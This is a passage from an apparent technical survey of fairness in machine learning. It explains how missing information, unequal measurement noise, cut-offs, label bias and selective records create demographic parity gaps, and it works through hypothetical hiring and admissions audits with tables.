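Their Theorem 2.3 bounds a score's calibration gap, the average distance between the score and the share of positives among members of the same group who receive it. For squared error, the bound is 4√(excess error), where the excess is how far the score's error exceeds that of the calibrated Bayes score. For η, the excess is R. The proof in their appendix gives a tighter bound, √(excess error).

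A limit on parity follows. With two groups of equal size and equal base rates, the difference in average over-prediction is at most twice the calibration gap, so the parity gap is at most 2√R. For groups of any size, the result is

parity gap ≤ √(R / (q(1 − q))).

To see why, let g be the parity gap. The groups' average over-predictions differ by g and sum to zero when weighted by group size, so they are (1 − q)g in A and −qg in B. The average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average, so R is at least q(1 − q)²g² + (1 − q)q²g² = q(1 − q)g².

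On the employer's test, the squared error of the best score is 0.16 without the group and 0.15625 with it. R is the difference, 0.00375, so the limit is 12.2 points, just above the actual gap of 12. With the theorem's factor of 4, the limit would be 49 points.

Because of the square root, a feature that hardly improves accuracy can make a large difference to parity. Knowing the group reduces the employer's squared error by just over 2%, which many modellers would consider too little to justify an extra input, but leaving the group out creates a 12-point gap. With groups of equal size, R must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a gap of no more than 2 points in this way. If one group makes up 10% of the population, R must be at most 0.000036.

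R only limits how large the gap can be, so a large R does not prove that there is one. In the reversed form with b = q = 1/2, the tick alone does not help predict y, but the tick and the group together determine it exactly. R is 0.25 and the limit is 100 points, yet the actual gap is zero. Liu and colleagues also give a version in which η's departure from calibration by group is at most a constant times the square root of the conditional mutual information between the target y and the group s given the input x. This information is zero exactly when y and s are conditionally independent given x.

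The same argument applies to a trained model's score if R is replaced by the model's total excess error. Liu and colleagues divide this error into three parts: error from learning on a finite sample, error from using a type of model that cannot represent η, and R. More data reduces the first part and a more flexible model reduces the second, but neither reduces R, which depends only on the information missing from the input.

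Liu and colleagues also prove that when base rates differ between groups, a score with low enough excess error must violate independence, which is demographic parity applied to scores. Their lower bound on the violation is the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall base rate, minus 2√(excess error). When base rates are equal, the first term is zero, so the bound doesn't require any violation. In that case, the closer a score comes to the calibrated Bayes score, the closer its group averages come to the common base rate. Their abstract could be read as saying that better learning always means less parity, which is wrong in this case.

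Their experiments suggest that R is often small in data with many features. They trained logistic regression with and without the group variable on the Adult dataset, which records whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. Leaving the variable out made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the confidence intervals for the groups' actual outcomes overlapped in every tenth of the score range. But overlapping intervals are weak evidence about parity, because small errors in the same direction at every score add up in the average, as they do for the employer.

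### Equal targets and unequal measurement

Imprecise measurement can keep an input from revealing y. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that this measurement noise can affect groups differently even if it is the same for every individual, the labels are correct and the data are unlimited. They study least-squares regression, which predicts a numerical target using the linear rule with the smallest squared error. For such a target, the equivalent of the parity gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions.

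Their formulas apply to a hypothetical case in which a college wants to predict an entrance-exam result, y = z₁ + z₂, where z₁ is a student's knowledge of mathematics and z₂ is knowledge of literature. There are two groups of equal size, and group A is on average one point ahead in mathematics and one point behind in literature. Within each group, knowledge of each subject is normally distributed with variance 1, and the two subjects are unrelated. The differences cancel in the total, so exam results have the same distribution in both groups.

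The college sees a perfect mathematics mark and a literature mark that contains random noise of variance 1. Pooling the groups raises the variance of knowledge in each subject to 1.25 and gives the two subjects a covariance of −0.25, because the group that is stronger in one is weaker in the other. Noise raises the variance of the literature mark to 2.25. Each mark has a covariance of 1 with the exam result, so the least-squares weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy

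1.25w₁ − 0.25w₂ = 1,

−0.25w₁ + 2.25w₂ = 1.

The solution is w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 6/11. The model gives mathematics more weight because that mark is more reliable. Group A's one-point lead in mathematics adds 10/11 to its average prediction, while its one-point deficit in literature subtracts only 6/11. The model's predictions are therefore 4/11 of a point higher for A on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation, although the two groups do equally well in the exam.

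The best prediction, E[Y | X], is slightly curved here, but its gap is also about 0.36. At any given pair of marks, members of A score half a point lower on the exam on average than members of B, because the literature mark is noisy and the best estimate lies between what the mark suggests and the group's average. The conditional covariance is negative at every input, so values at different inputs don't cancel.

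The gap depends on which strength the college measures better. If both marks had noise of variance 1, both weights would be 1/2 and the groups' average predictions would be equal. If the college dropped the literature mark, the weight on mathematics and the gap would both be 0.8. Noise cannot produce this effect with a single feature. If y depends only on z₁, groups with the same average y have the same average z₁, so a straight line gives them the same average prediction.

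Giving the model each student's group closes the gap here, as it did for the employer. The weights become 1 and 1/2, and the model subtracts half a point from everyone in group A. But students with the same knowledge then get predictions that differ by half a point on average if they are in different groups. Khani and Liang call this a counterfactual loss discrepancy and prove that, in their setting, using the group removes the difference in average error between groups only by creating such differences between similar individuals.

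### What datasets show

Khani and Liang tested their predictions on three datasets: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, final grades of 20,798 law students, and final grades of 649 pupils in a Portuguese school. They grouped the communities by racial composition, the law students by race and separately by sex, and the pupils by sex. They then either added random noise to every feature except the group, or added so much noise to features, one at a time, that the model effectively could not use them.

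As noise increased, regression models that excluded group membership increasingly underestimated one group relative to the other in every comparison except law students by sex. There, the groups had nearly the same average features, and their average grades differed by only 0.005 standard deviations. In the other comparisons, the groups' average targets differed by between 0.26 and 1.10 standard deviations. Models that included group membership had an average error of zero in both groups, but they gave membership more weight as noise increased, except where the groups' averages were similar.

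These experiments support the theory about errors, but none of them compares groups with nearly equal targets and very different features, as in the entrance exam. They also measure the difference in average error, which is the parity gap only when the groups' average targets are equal. When those averages differ, enough noise makes a model predict the overall average for everyone. This satisfies parity perfectly but leaves a difference in average error as large as the difference between the groups' average targets.

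In a further experiment, Khani and Liang came closer to equal base rates by reweighting the data so that both groups had the same average features and the same average target. The regression without group membership then had the same average error in both groups, even when its training data included people from before the reweighting. This must hold for any linear score, because its average in a group depends only on that group's average features. Equal feature averages therefore give linear models equal average scores, however entangled the individual features may be.

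More direct evidence comes from Parikh and colleagues, who trained models on subsets of several datasets chosen so that the groups had equal base rates. One was COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They report the difference between the groups' average errors, which equals the difference in average scores when base rates match. This difference was 6 percentage points for a model trained without any fairness constraint and without the group as an input. Part of the gap may come from imperfect learning, so it is not a measurement of η. By the limit above, an excess squared error of only 0.0009 is enough for a 6-point gap when the groups are of equal size. When they turned the same model's scores into yes-or-no decisions, the groups' positive-prediction rates differed by 14 points.

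## When yes-or-no decisions are equal across groups

Equal average scores are enough for parity if an employer accepts each person with a probability equal to their score, but most employers apply a cut-off. Adding the language of schooling to the employer's records made the average scores equal, but the scores for a pass and a fail still differed between the groups: 0.75 and 0.125 in group A, 0.875 and 0.25 in group B. The parity gap therefore depends on where the employer sets the cut-off.

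| Cut-off | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 60% | 100% | −40 points |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0% | 40% | −40 points |
| Above 0.875 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

An employer with a cut-off of 0.5 favours group A, while one with a cut-off of 0.8 hires only from group B.

### What a cut-off requires

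A thresholded Bayes classifier with cut-off c satisfies demographic parity when the same share of each group has a score above c:

P(η(X) > c | s = A) = P(η(X) > c | s = B).

This depends on how the scores are distributed within each group, and two distributions with the same average can have different shares above c.

The gap in average scores is nevertheless related to the gaps at individual cut-offs. Someone with a score of 0.75 has a 75% chance of exceeding a cut-off drawn at random between 0 and 1. Accepting people with probability η(x) therefore has the same effect as drawing a new cut-off for each person, and the gap in average scores is the average of the gaps at all cut-offs:

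E[η(X) | A] − E[η(X) | B] = ∫₀¹ [P(η(X) > c | A) − P(η(X) > c | B)] dc.

In the table, a 20-point gap in favour of A across half the range of cut-offs offsets a 40-point gap in favour of B across a quarter of it. Whenever two groups have equal average scores but different distributions, some cut-offs must favour one group and some the other.

Parity holds at every cut-off if the score η(X) is independent of s, meaning that scores have the same distribution in both groups. The input X may still reveal a great deal about the group, as long as the score does not. If an employer uses one fixed cut-off, parity only requires that the same share of each group score above it, which is a weaker condition than independence. But parity could then fail if the employer changed the cut-off.

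### Which inputs meet the requirement

Suppose base rates are equal. If the input determines y, the score is y itself, so both average scores and decisions are equal across groups. They are also equal if the input separates into two independent parts, such as the reference letter and the postcode. The best score then depends only on the letter, which has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds at any cut-off.

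An input that reveals s guarantees only equal average scores across groups. The two-bit example, in which the test is flawless for group A and everyone in group B fails, shows this most clearly. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the employer now sees s as well as x. Each person in group A then has a score of 0 or 1, while everyone in group B has a score of b, the base rate.

| Base rate | Input | Gap in average scores | Gap at cut-off 1/2 |
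|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | x | 24.7 points | 30 points |
| 0.3 | x and s | 0 points | 30 points |
| 0.7 | x | 32.3 points | 0 points |
| 0.7 | x and s | 0 points | −30 points |

At a base rate of 0.3, adding group membership to the inputs removes the gap in average scores without changing any decisions. The employer still accepts the 30% of group A who are qualified and nobody from group B, whose scores are all 0.3.

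At a base rate of 0.7, adding the group to the inputs creates a gap in acceptance rates. An employer who sees only x accepts everyone and is wrong about 30% of applicants. One who also sees s rejects the unqualified members of A but still accepts all of B, since everyone in B has a score of 0.7. This halves the error rate to 15%, but group B's acceptance rate is now 30 points higher than group A's. With the group in the input, no cut-off strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies parity, because group A's acceptance rate always equals the base rate b, while group B's is either 0% or 100%.

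In the remaining case, the groups have equal average scores because the conditional covariances of y and s cancel across inputs. If a group-blind score takes only two values, equal averages also guarantee equal decisions, because a group's average determines the share of its members with the higher score. This is why the form with reversed boxes satisfied parity at every cut-off when its averages were equal. With more than two values, the covariances can cancel while the shares above a cut-off differ, as in the noisy test below.

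### Information and the spread of scores

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same problem in terms of a group's risk distribution, the distribution of η(X) within that group. When the input includes the group, the mean of this distribution is the group's base rate. The better the input predicts the target, the further the scores spread from the mean towards 0 and 1. The positive-prediction rate is the share of the distribution above the cut-off, so two groups with the same base rate can have different positive-prediction rates because the features predict better in one of them.

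A decision-maker could exploit this. In a hypothetical example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who tend to live in postal districts with high default rates. Within each district, Black and white applicants default about equally often. The bank scores people by district alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. The scores are calibrated by group, yet creditworthy Black applicants in high-default districts can no longer qualify for a loan.

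Corbett-Davies and Goel also measured the effect of removing information, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They estimated each defendant's risk of rearrest for a violent offence and assumed that a court would detain anyone with a risk above 25%. They then merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in a merged set its average risk. About 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, so merging moved their scores towards a mean below the cut-off, and the court would have detained fewer of them. White defendants had a lower base rate, 12%, which also affects comparisons between the two groups. But the merging changed only the information about Black defendants, so it isolates the effect of the spread of risk scores on their detention rate.

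### A test that is less reliable for one group

Unequal information often comes from unequal measurement noise. In Khani and Liang's entrance exam, the noise was the same for everyone, and the gap arose because the groups had different strengths. Here the groups have identical abilities, but a test measures one group more precisely than the other.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the standard model. A test score t is a person's ability plus random noise, both normally distributed. The test's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability:

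ρ = Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(noise)).

An employer who knows a person's group and test score expects their ability to be

(1 − ρ) × group average + ρ × t.

The less reliable the test, the closer this estimate stays to the group average. Suppose ability has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the test has reliability 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The noise then has variance 0.25 in A and 1 in B. For a test score t, expected ability is 0.8t in A and 0.5t in B. These estimates have mean 0 in both groups, with standard deviations of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 in A and √0.5 ≈ 0.71 in B.

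| Rule | Selected in A (reliability 0.8) | Selected in B (reliability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ability above 1 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Expected ability above 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Expected ability above −1 | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| Raw test score above 1.5 | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Raw test score above −1.5 | 91.0% | 85.6% |

To reach an expected ability of 1, a member of A needs a test score of 1.25 and a member of B needs 2. Few people in B score that high, even with the extra noise. When the cut-off is −1, the employer rejects only those who look clearly weak, and an unreliable test makes fewer people in B look that way.

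The rule with a cut-off of 1 is also a thresholded Bayes classifier for a yes-or-no target. If "qualified" means having an ability above 1, then 15.9% of each group is qualified. Given someone's group and test score, their ability is normally distributed around its expected value, so their chance of being qualified is above 50% exactly when their expected ability is above 1.

A group-blind employer who selects on raw scores favours B instead, because noise spreads out the raw scores in B and more of its members exceed a high cut-off by luck. If the groups are of equal size, expected ability given the test score alone rises with the score, so selecting people who score above 1.5 is the same as selecting those whose group-blind expected ability is above 0.96. These group-blind predictions also average 0 in both groups. For the same positive score, members of A are more able on average than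 members of B, and for the same negative score they are less able, so the covariances cancel. The acceptance rates still differ by more than 5 points.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists studied this effect, which they called statistical discrimination, decades before it appeared in machine learning. They wanted to explain why employers with no prejudice and only limited information might treat workers from different groups differently. In Edmund Phelps's influential 1972 model, employers combine a test score with the worker's race or sex. Aigner and Cain report that for most of his paper Phelps gave both groups the same noise in test scores but different averages and spreads of ability, whereas later authors credit him with equal abilities and unequal noise.

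Aigner and Cain argued that unequal test reliability alone does not produce discrimination if employers hire everyone and pay them their expected productivity. High scorers in the less reliably tested group earn less than equally high scorers in the other group, and low scorers earn more. Average pay is the same in both groups, which is the wage equivalent of equal average scores.

Their conclusion changes when employers hire only from the top of the distribution. In their model, based on work by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, high scorers are still at a disadvantage, but the low scorers who would have benefited are not hired. In an extreme version, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and employers hire only people whose expected productivity is above the common average. Half of the white workers and none of the Black workers get jobs. The two-bit input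 with s added is likewise a perfect test for one group and an uninformative one for the other.

Aigner and Cain cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college admissions exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. They thought the selection model was more relevant to college admissions than to jobs. They doubted that statistical theories explained much of the discrimination in labour markets, partly because large differences in reliability should encourage firms to develop better tests for the group that existing tests measure badly.

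### Selecting a fixed number of people

Colleges and employers often have a fixed number of places, so the cut-off is whatever score fills them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for two ways of ranking candidates. A group-oblivious selector ranks them by raw estimates of quality, either because it does not know how noisy the estimates are or because it is not allowed to use group membership. A Bayesian-optimal selector knows how noisy the estimates are for each group and ranks candidates by expected quality.

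Suppose true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and the estimates are unbiased. When there are places for fewer than half of the candidates, the group-oblivious selector takes a larger share of the noisily measured group than of the other group, and the Bayesian-optimal selector takes a smaller share. When there are places for more than half, the reverse is true. When there are places for exactly half, both selectors satisfy demographic parity.

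In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, suppose the groups are of equal size and there are places for 10.5% of candidates. Selecting on expected ability takes 13.2% of A and 7.9% of B. Selecting on raw scores, with a cut-off of 1.58, takes 7.9% of A and 13.2% of B. Whether the selector uses group membership therefore determines which group has the advantage, but the gap is the same size either way.

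Emelianov and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, requiring a group-oblivious selector to take the same share of each group raises the average quality of the people selected, unless exactly half of all candidates are selected. In the example, the average ability of those selected is 1.34 under the raw-score rule, 1.39 if the selector takes the best 10.5% of each group, and 1.40 under the rule based on expected ability. Parity helps only because the group-oblivious selector ignores differences in noise, so it cannot improve on a selector that already accounts for them.

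These results depend on the estimates being unbiased and on quality having the same distribution in both groups. In the more general theorem, the group-oblivious selector favours the noisily measured group only if the share of candidates selected is below

Φ((Δμ − Δβ) / Δσ̂).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other symbols are differences between the noisily measured group and the other group: Δμ in average quality, Δβ in the amount by which the estimates understate quality, and Δσ̂ in the standard deviation of the estimates. Without bias or a difference in average quality, the expression is Φ(0) = 1/2. If the test also understates the quality of everyone in group B by half a point, the expression falls to about 0.046, so B has the higher selection rate only when there are places for fewer than 4.6% of candidates. So a modest bias can outweigh a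 large difference in noise for most levels of selectivity.

The assumption that quality is normally distributed matters less. In simulations with uniform, beta and Pareto distributions, Emelianov and colleagues found that parity lowered the average quality of a group-oblivious selection by at most 0.1% and raised it by as much as 60%. In an earlier version of the work, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) tested parity on the marks of 384,977 candidates in an Indian university entrance exam. They treated the marks as true quality and added artificial noise, usually more for women than for men. Parity improved the selection when the noise was much larger for women. When the noise was similar and there were few places, parity lowered average quality by about 2%, because more men had very high marks. The experiment shows how real distributions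 of marks interact with unequal noise, but because the noise was invented, it is not evidence of how unequally real exams measure men and women.

### When less information raises a group's rate

When ability and noise are normally distributed, a group-aware employer with a high standard always accepts fewer people from the group it measures less well, but this does not hold in general. Suppose that 30% of each group is qualified and that a pass-or-fail test is always right for group A but wrong for 20% of group B. The test then passes 30% of A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of B. In B, 63% of those who pass are qualified, so an employer who knows the groups and uses a cut-off of 1/2 on the probability of being qualified accepts everyone who passes. Group B therefore has the higher acceptance rate, although the cut-off is well above the 30% base rate. If the employer raises the cut-off to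 0.7, B's acceptance rate falls to zero while A's remains 30%.

The same kind of noise can leave parity intact. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an example in which half of the population is positive and all the errors in a yes-or-no signal fall on one group. False positives and false negatives balance, so following the signal gives both groups a positive-prediction rate of 50%. The rule still violates equalized odds because only one group has errors. A group-blind rule that must satisfy equalized odds has to ignore the signal. Equal acceptance rates are therefore no evidence that a test works equally well for both groups.

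Unequal noise is also harder to correct than bias. In the admissions model of *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020), a college can cancel a systematic understatement of one group's ability by adding it back, but it needs more measurements to get information that its existing ones lack. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, averaging four independent tests for each member of B would reduce the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the reliability to 0.8. Expected ability would then have the same distribution in both groups, and parity would hold at every cut-off.

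All these calculations assume that applicants cannot influence their test scores. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) models applicants who can pay to raise their scores, for example through coaching, and an employer who would reject everyone without a test. As in the simpler models, groups with noisier tests have lower approval rates. But coaching is a safer investment when the test is precise, so greater precision also leads more unqualified people to buy coaching. Once tests are precise enough, this effect outweighs the direct benefit of further precision, and the employer may prefer to invite applications from the group with the noisier test, even though it will approve a smaller share of them.

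## Measuring the gap in a trained model and finding its source

In practice, nobody knows η exactly. An auditor has a trained model whose scores approximate it and a sample of people whose groups and outcomes are on record. A parity gap in such a model can come from unequal base rates, from missing information that s would supply, from an input that predicts the target better in one group than in the other, or from a model that does not yet predict as well as its input allows. An auditor can separate these sources in six steps:

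1. Record each group's base rate, average score and acceptance rate, with standard errors.
2. Compare the base rates.
3. Compare the average score with the base rate within each group.
4. Retrain the model with s as an extra input.
5. Retrain it without s, using more data or a larger model.
6. Vary the cut-off.

In a hypothetical audit, an employer's group-blind model accepts everyone who scores above 0.5. The auditor tests it on 1,000 members of each group who were not in the training data. The model gives only three different scores.

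| Score | People in A | Qualified in A | People in B | Qualified in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 360 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 40 | 360 | 158 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 350 | 280 | 196 |

With both groups pooled, every score is accurate. Of the 780 people who score 0.7, for example, 546 are qualified, which is 70%.

### Recording the rates

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 (0.015) | 0.40 (0.015) | 0.00 (0.022) |
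| Average score | 0.46 (0.008) | 0.34 (0.008) | 0.12 (0.011) |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 (0.016) | 0.28 (0.014) | 0.22 (0.021) |
| Average of score minus outcome | +0.06 (0.012) | −0.06 (0.014) | 0.12 (0.019) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, the typical error from observing a sample instead of the whole population. For a share p of n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Chance rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors, so the 22-point parity gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

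The formula assumes that the records are independent. One chest X-ray test set that Parikh and colleagues used has 35,078 images from 12,551 patients. Images of the same patient resemble each other, so a standard error calculated from the number of images instead of the number of patients is too small.

The ratio of the acceptance rates is worth recording as well as the difference, because a gap can be large by one measure and small by the other. In *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, one model making healthcare decisions gave Black people an adverse outcome nine times as often as Asian people, but the difference was only 0.8 percentage points because adverse outcomes were rare. Another model had a gap of 11.8 points between genders and a ratio of only 1.3. In the employer's case, the ratio is 0.50/0.28, or about 1.8.

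### Comparing base rates and average scores

Unequal base rates can produce a parity gap that a model can close only by making errors, as *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) notes for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The base rates are equal in the employer's sample and unlikely to differ by more than about 4 points in the population, so they cannot explain a 22-point gap.

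The auditor next compares the average score with the base rate within each group. The average is 6 points too high in group A and 6 points too low in group B. The pooled average of 0.40 hides these errors because they cancel. If both averages had matched their base rates, the auditor could have gone straight to varying the cut-off.

The auditor can also see which scores are responsible. A score of 0.7 is accurate for both groups. Among applicants who score 0.3, only 13% of group A but 44% of group B are qualified, and this score accounts for 5 of the 6 points of over-prediction in A. The model underrates qualified members of B who look mediocre on paper, so the employer should look for more informative data about applicants like them.

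In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) recommend a similar search for subgroups in which a model's errors differ most. Among managers and executives in the Adult data, their model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, respectively. They suggest that the available features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

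### Retraining with and without the group

The auditor now retrains the model with s as an extra input, for diagnosis only. Adding s to a single model is usually better than training a separate model for each group. In preliminary tests by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, separate models had higher error rates in both groups because each had less training data.

| Model | Average score in A | Average score in B | Squared error |
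|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.1764 |
| Original with s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1684 |
| Larger, without s | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1731 |
| Larger with s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1673 |

With s included, both average scores equal the base rate. This shows that the original score lacked something that s supplies, but it doesn't show why. The input may not contain the information, or it may contain it in a form that the original model could not use. Many methods would equalise the averages in either case. For instance, logistic regression with a separate constant for each group matches each group's average score to its base rate in the training data, unless a penalty restricts the constants. If the averages still differed from the base rates in the test data, the auditor would suspect such a penalty, too little training data, or a difference between the training and test populations.

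Retraining without s separates the two explanations. In the example, the original model gave two kinds of applicant the same score of 0.3. The larger model gives one kind 0.2 and the other, which is more common in group B, 0.4. The groups' average scores move to 0.45 and 0.35, so the gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 10. Those 2 points came from the original model not being optimal. If the larger model is the best possible, the other 10 come from information missing from the input.

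The squared errors are consistent with this result. Under the same assumption, the original model's error is 0.0091 above the lowest achievable error. The larger model removes 0.0033 of this excess, and the remaining 0.0058 disappears only when s is added.

An auditor cannot rule out that a larger model would do better. Liu and colleagues note that how far a model is from the best possible score generally cannot be determined from experimental data, so they looked at trends. On the Adult data, they measured how much the share of high earners at a given score differed between each group and the whole population. The average difference fell as they added training data, approaching zero for race, and rose when they removed features or restricted the model more strongly.

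The auditor can therefore plot the difference in over-prediction against the amount of training data. If the curve is still falling, the model is not yet optimal. If it levels off, either the input lacks information or the type of model is too limited, and the auditor can tell which only by trying more flexible models.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag extrapolated such curves, which is possible because error rates usually fall towards a limit as a power of the sample size. In the Adult data, the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that with unlimited data, false-negative rates would still differ by about 4 percentage points and false-positive rates by about 8.

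An auditor can convert these error curves into acceptance rates. The employer's model accepts 87.5% of the qualified and 25% of the unqualified applicants in group A, compared with 49% and 14% in group B. In each group, 40% of applicants are qualified, so the parity gap is 0.4 × 38.5 + 0.6 × 11 = 22 percentage points.

### Varying the cut-off

At the employer's cut-off of 0.5, every retrained model still accepts 50% of A and 28% of B. The reason becomes clear when we look at other cut-offs.

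| Cut-off | Original: A | Original: B | Gap | With s: A | With s: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 64% | +16 points | 50% | 64% | −14 points |
| 0.4 | 50% | 28% | +22 points | 50% | 64% | −14 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 28% | +22 points | 50% | 28% | +22 points |

The original model favours A at every cut-off in the table, as expected when its scores are too high for A and too low for B. With s included, the favoured group depends on the cut-off. Because the two groups have equal average scores, this change in direction indicates that the input is more informative for one group than for the other. The input separates qualified from unqualified people better in A, so the scores that include s have a standard deviation of 0.30 in A and 0.23 in B.

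Most of the gap in average scores therefore comes from missing information about the group, but supplying that information would not change any decision at the employer's cut-off. To reduce the gap in decisions without changing the cut-off or constraining the model, the employer would need data that better identify qualified members of group B.

### Labels that differ from the target

All six steps treat the recorded label as the truth. Suppose half of group B is qualified, but managers recorded a fifth of those people as unqualified. The recorded base rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the audit gives the same results as before. But the true base rates differ by 10 points, and the original model underestimates B by 16 points rather than the 6 measured in the audit. Retraining with s raises B's average score to 0.40, which appears to solve the problem but leaves B's scores 10 points too low.

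Comparing scores with recorded labels cannot reveal this error. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a fresh assessment of a random sample of applicants. In hiring, the evidence can also come from an audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness*, use audit studies to check hiring classifiers whose developers resampled historical training data to offset differences between groups.

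### Records that leave people out

The data may also be incomplete in a way that depends on both y and s. Suppose the employer's files contain everyone from group A and every qualified member of group B, but only half of B's unqualified members. If 25% of group B is qualified, the files contain 250 qualified members for every 375 unqualified ones, a base rate of 0.40. The audit would then find equal base rates only because records are missing. In the whole population, the model would accept 0.25 × 49% + 0.75 × 14% = 22.75% of group B, and the parity gap would be about 27 points instead of 22.

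Selection can also create a dependence between y and s where none existed, because presence in the files, like a pass on the test, is a common effect of both.

Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, give an example with nine people, six of whom are in police records. All three young people on record are high-risk, compared with one of the three older people. Among all nine, the shares are much closer, at three of five young people and two of four older people. A classifier that is right about all six people on record satisfies equalized odds in the police data. But it is wrong about the other three, and across all nine it identifies every high-risk Black person but only one of the two high-risk white people.

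Their method uses biased records to compute the range of values a fairness measure could take, rather than a single figure. It combines the records with a causal diagram of how people came to be in the data and any available outside statistics, such as a census. If the diagram and statistics are correct, the true value must lie in this range. A simple version works for the employer. If the auditor knows only that the files contain between half and all of B's unqualified members, B's base rate is between 0.25 and 0.40, and the parity gap is between 22 and 27 points. Zhu and colleagues also show that selection does not always make a model unfair, so an auditor has to ask what determined whether someone was recorded.

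### Small groups and missing group records

It takes more data to find the source of a gap than to detect it. If the test sample had only 50 people from group B, the standard error of the parity gap would be 6.5 points, so a gap of 22 points would still be clear. But the 6-point difference between B's average score and its higher base rate would have a standard error of 6 points, so the auditor could not tell whether the model underestimated B.

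Measuring a small gap requires a large sample even when the groups are the same size. With acceptance rates near 50%, getting the gap's standard error down to 1 percentage point requires about 5,000 people per group. On the Adult data, Chen, Johansson and Sontag estimated the difference between men's and women's error rates at 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 6.9 points.

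When nobody has recorded s, an auditor cannot compare the groups directly. Guessing s from surnames and addresses introduces the error that Chen, Kallus and colleagues derived, which can be as large as the gap itself. Asking a random sample of people for s is more reliable. With answers from 200 members of each group, the estimate of the employer's parity gap would have a standard error of just under 5 points, small enough to detect the gap. But if willingness to answer depends on both group and qualification, the sample has the same defect as the incomplete files. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) covers the risks that collecting such data poses to the people concerned.

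### Seven tasks with controlled base rates

Parikh and colleagues deliberately varied base rates, so several of these sources can be seen in real data. In three of their five tabular tasks, the groups were women and men, and the models predicted income in the Adult data, occupation in a Dutch census, and credit-card default in Taiwan. The other two tasks were to predict violent crime in US communities, grouped by racial composition, and reoffending in COMPAS, grouped by race. Two more tasks used chest X-rays to detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in women and men.

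The tabular tasks had four base-rate conditions: natural, equalized, and two in which the researchers removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. In the COMPAS training data, the two groups' natural base rates were 0.39 and 0.54. Equalizing made both 0.39, while the removals lowered the first group's rate to 0.24 or 0.14 and left the second at 0.54. For the X-rays, the researchers compared the data at its natural base rates with a version that left out half of the positive images of women.

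The study compared three training objectives. Unconstrained training only minimises prediction error. Marginal invariance also requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same target, which leads to equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

The unconstrained model had a 14-point parity gap on COMPAS even though the groups' base rates were equalized, so base rates cannot explain the gap. The groups' error rates added up to 74%, far above the lower bound of zero. The gap's reported uncertainty of 1 point covers only variation between three training runs. The full test set has 1,056 people, so sampling error adds at least 3 points, which is still far too little to explain the gap. Without the retraining steps, one cannot say how much of the gap comes from the input and how much from an imperfect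 model. Subsampling equalized the base rates, so the result describes a constructed population rather than defendants in general.

The X-ray models show a different pattern. In the version with fewer positive images of women, 20.5% of women's and 30.9% of men's test images were positive for edema. The unconstrained model's average score matched the base rate for women and was 1.3 points too low for men, so the gap in average scores was about 9 points, almost all of it due to base rates. Adding s would change little here, because the model's representation already reveals sex almost perfectly. The parity gap in decisions was larger, at 14.7 points, and the difference comes from the cut-off. (The labels are uncertain too, since the researchers counted uncertain diagnoses as positive and blank ones as negative.)

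The choice of cut-off mattered even more on the Adult data after the 50% removal. The researchers chose the cut-off that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, about 0.22, which gave the unconstrained model a parity gap of 40 points. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same model's gap was 24 points.

The table below gives results for all seven tasks after the 50% removal. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

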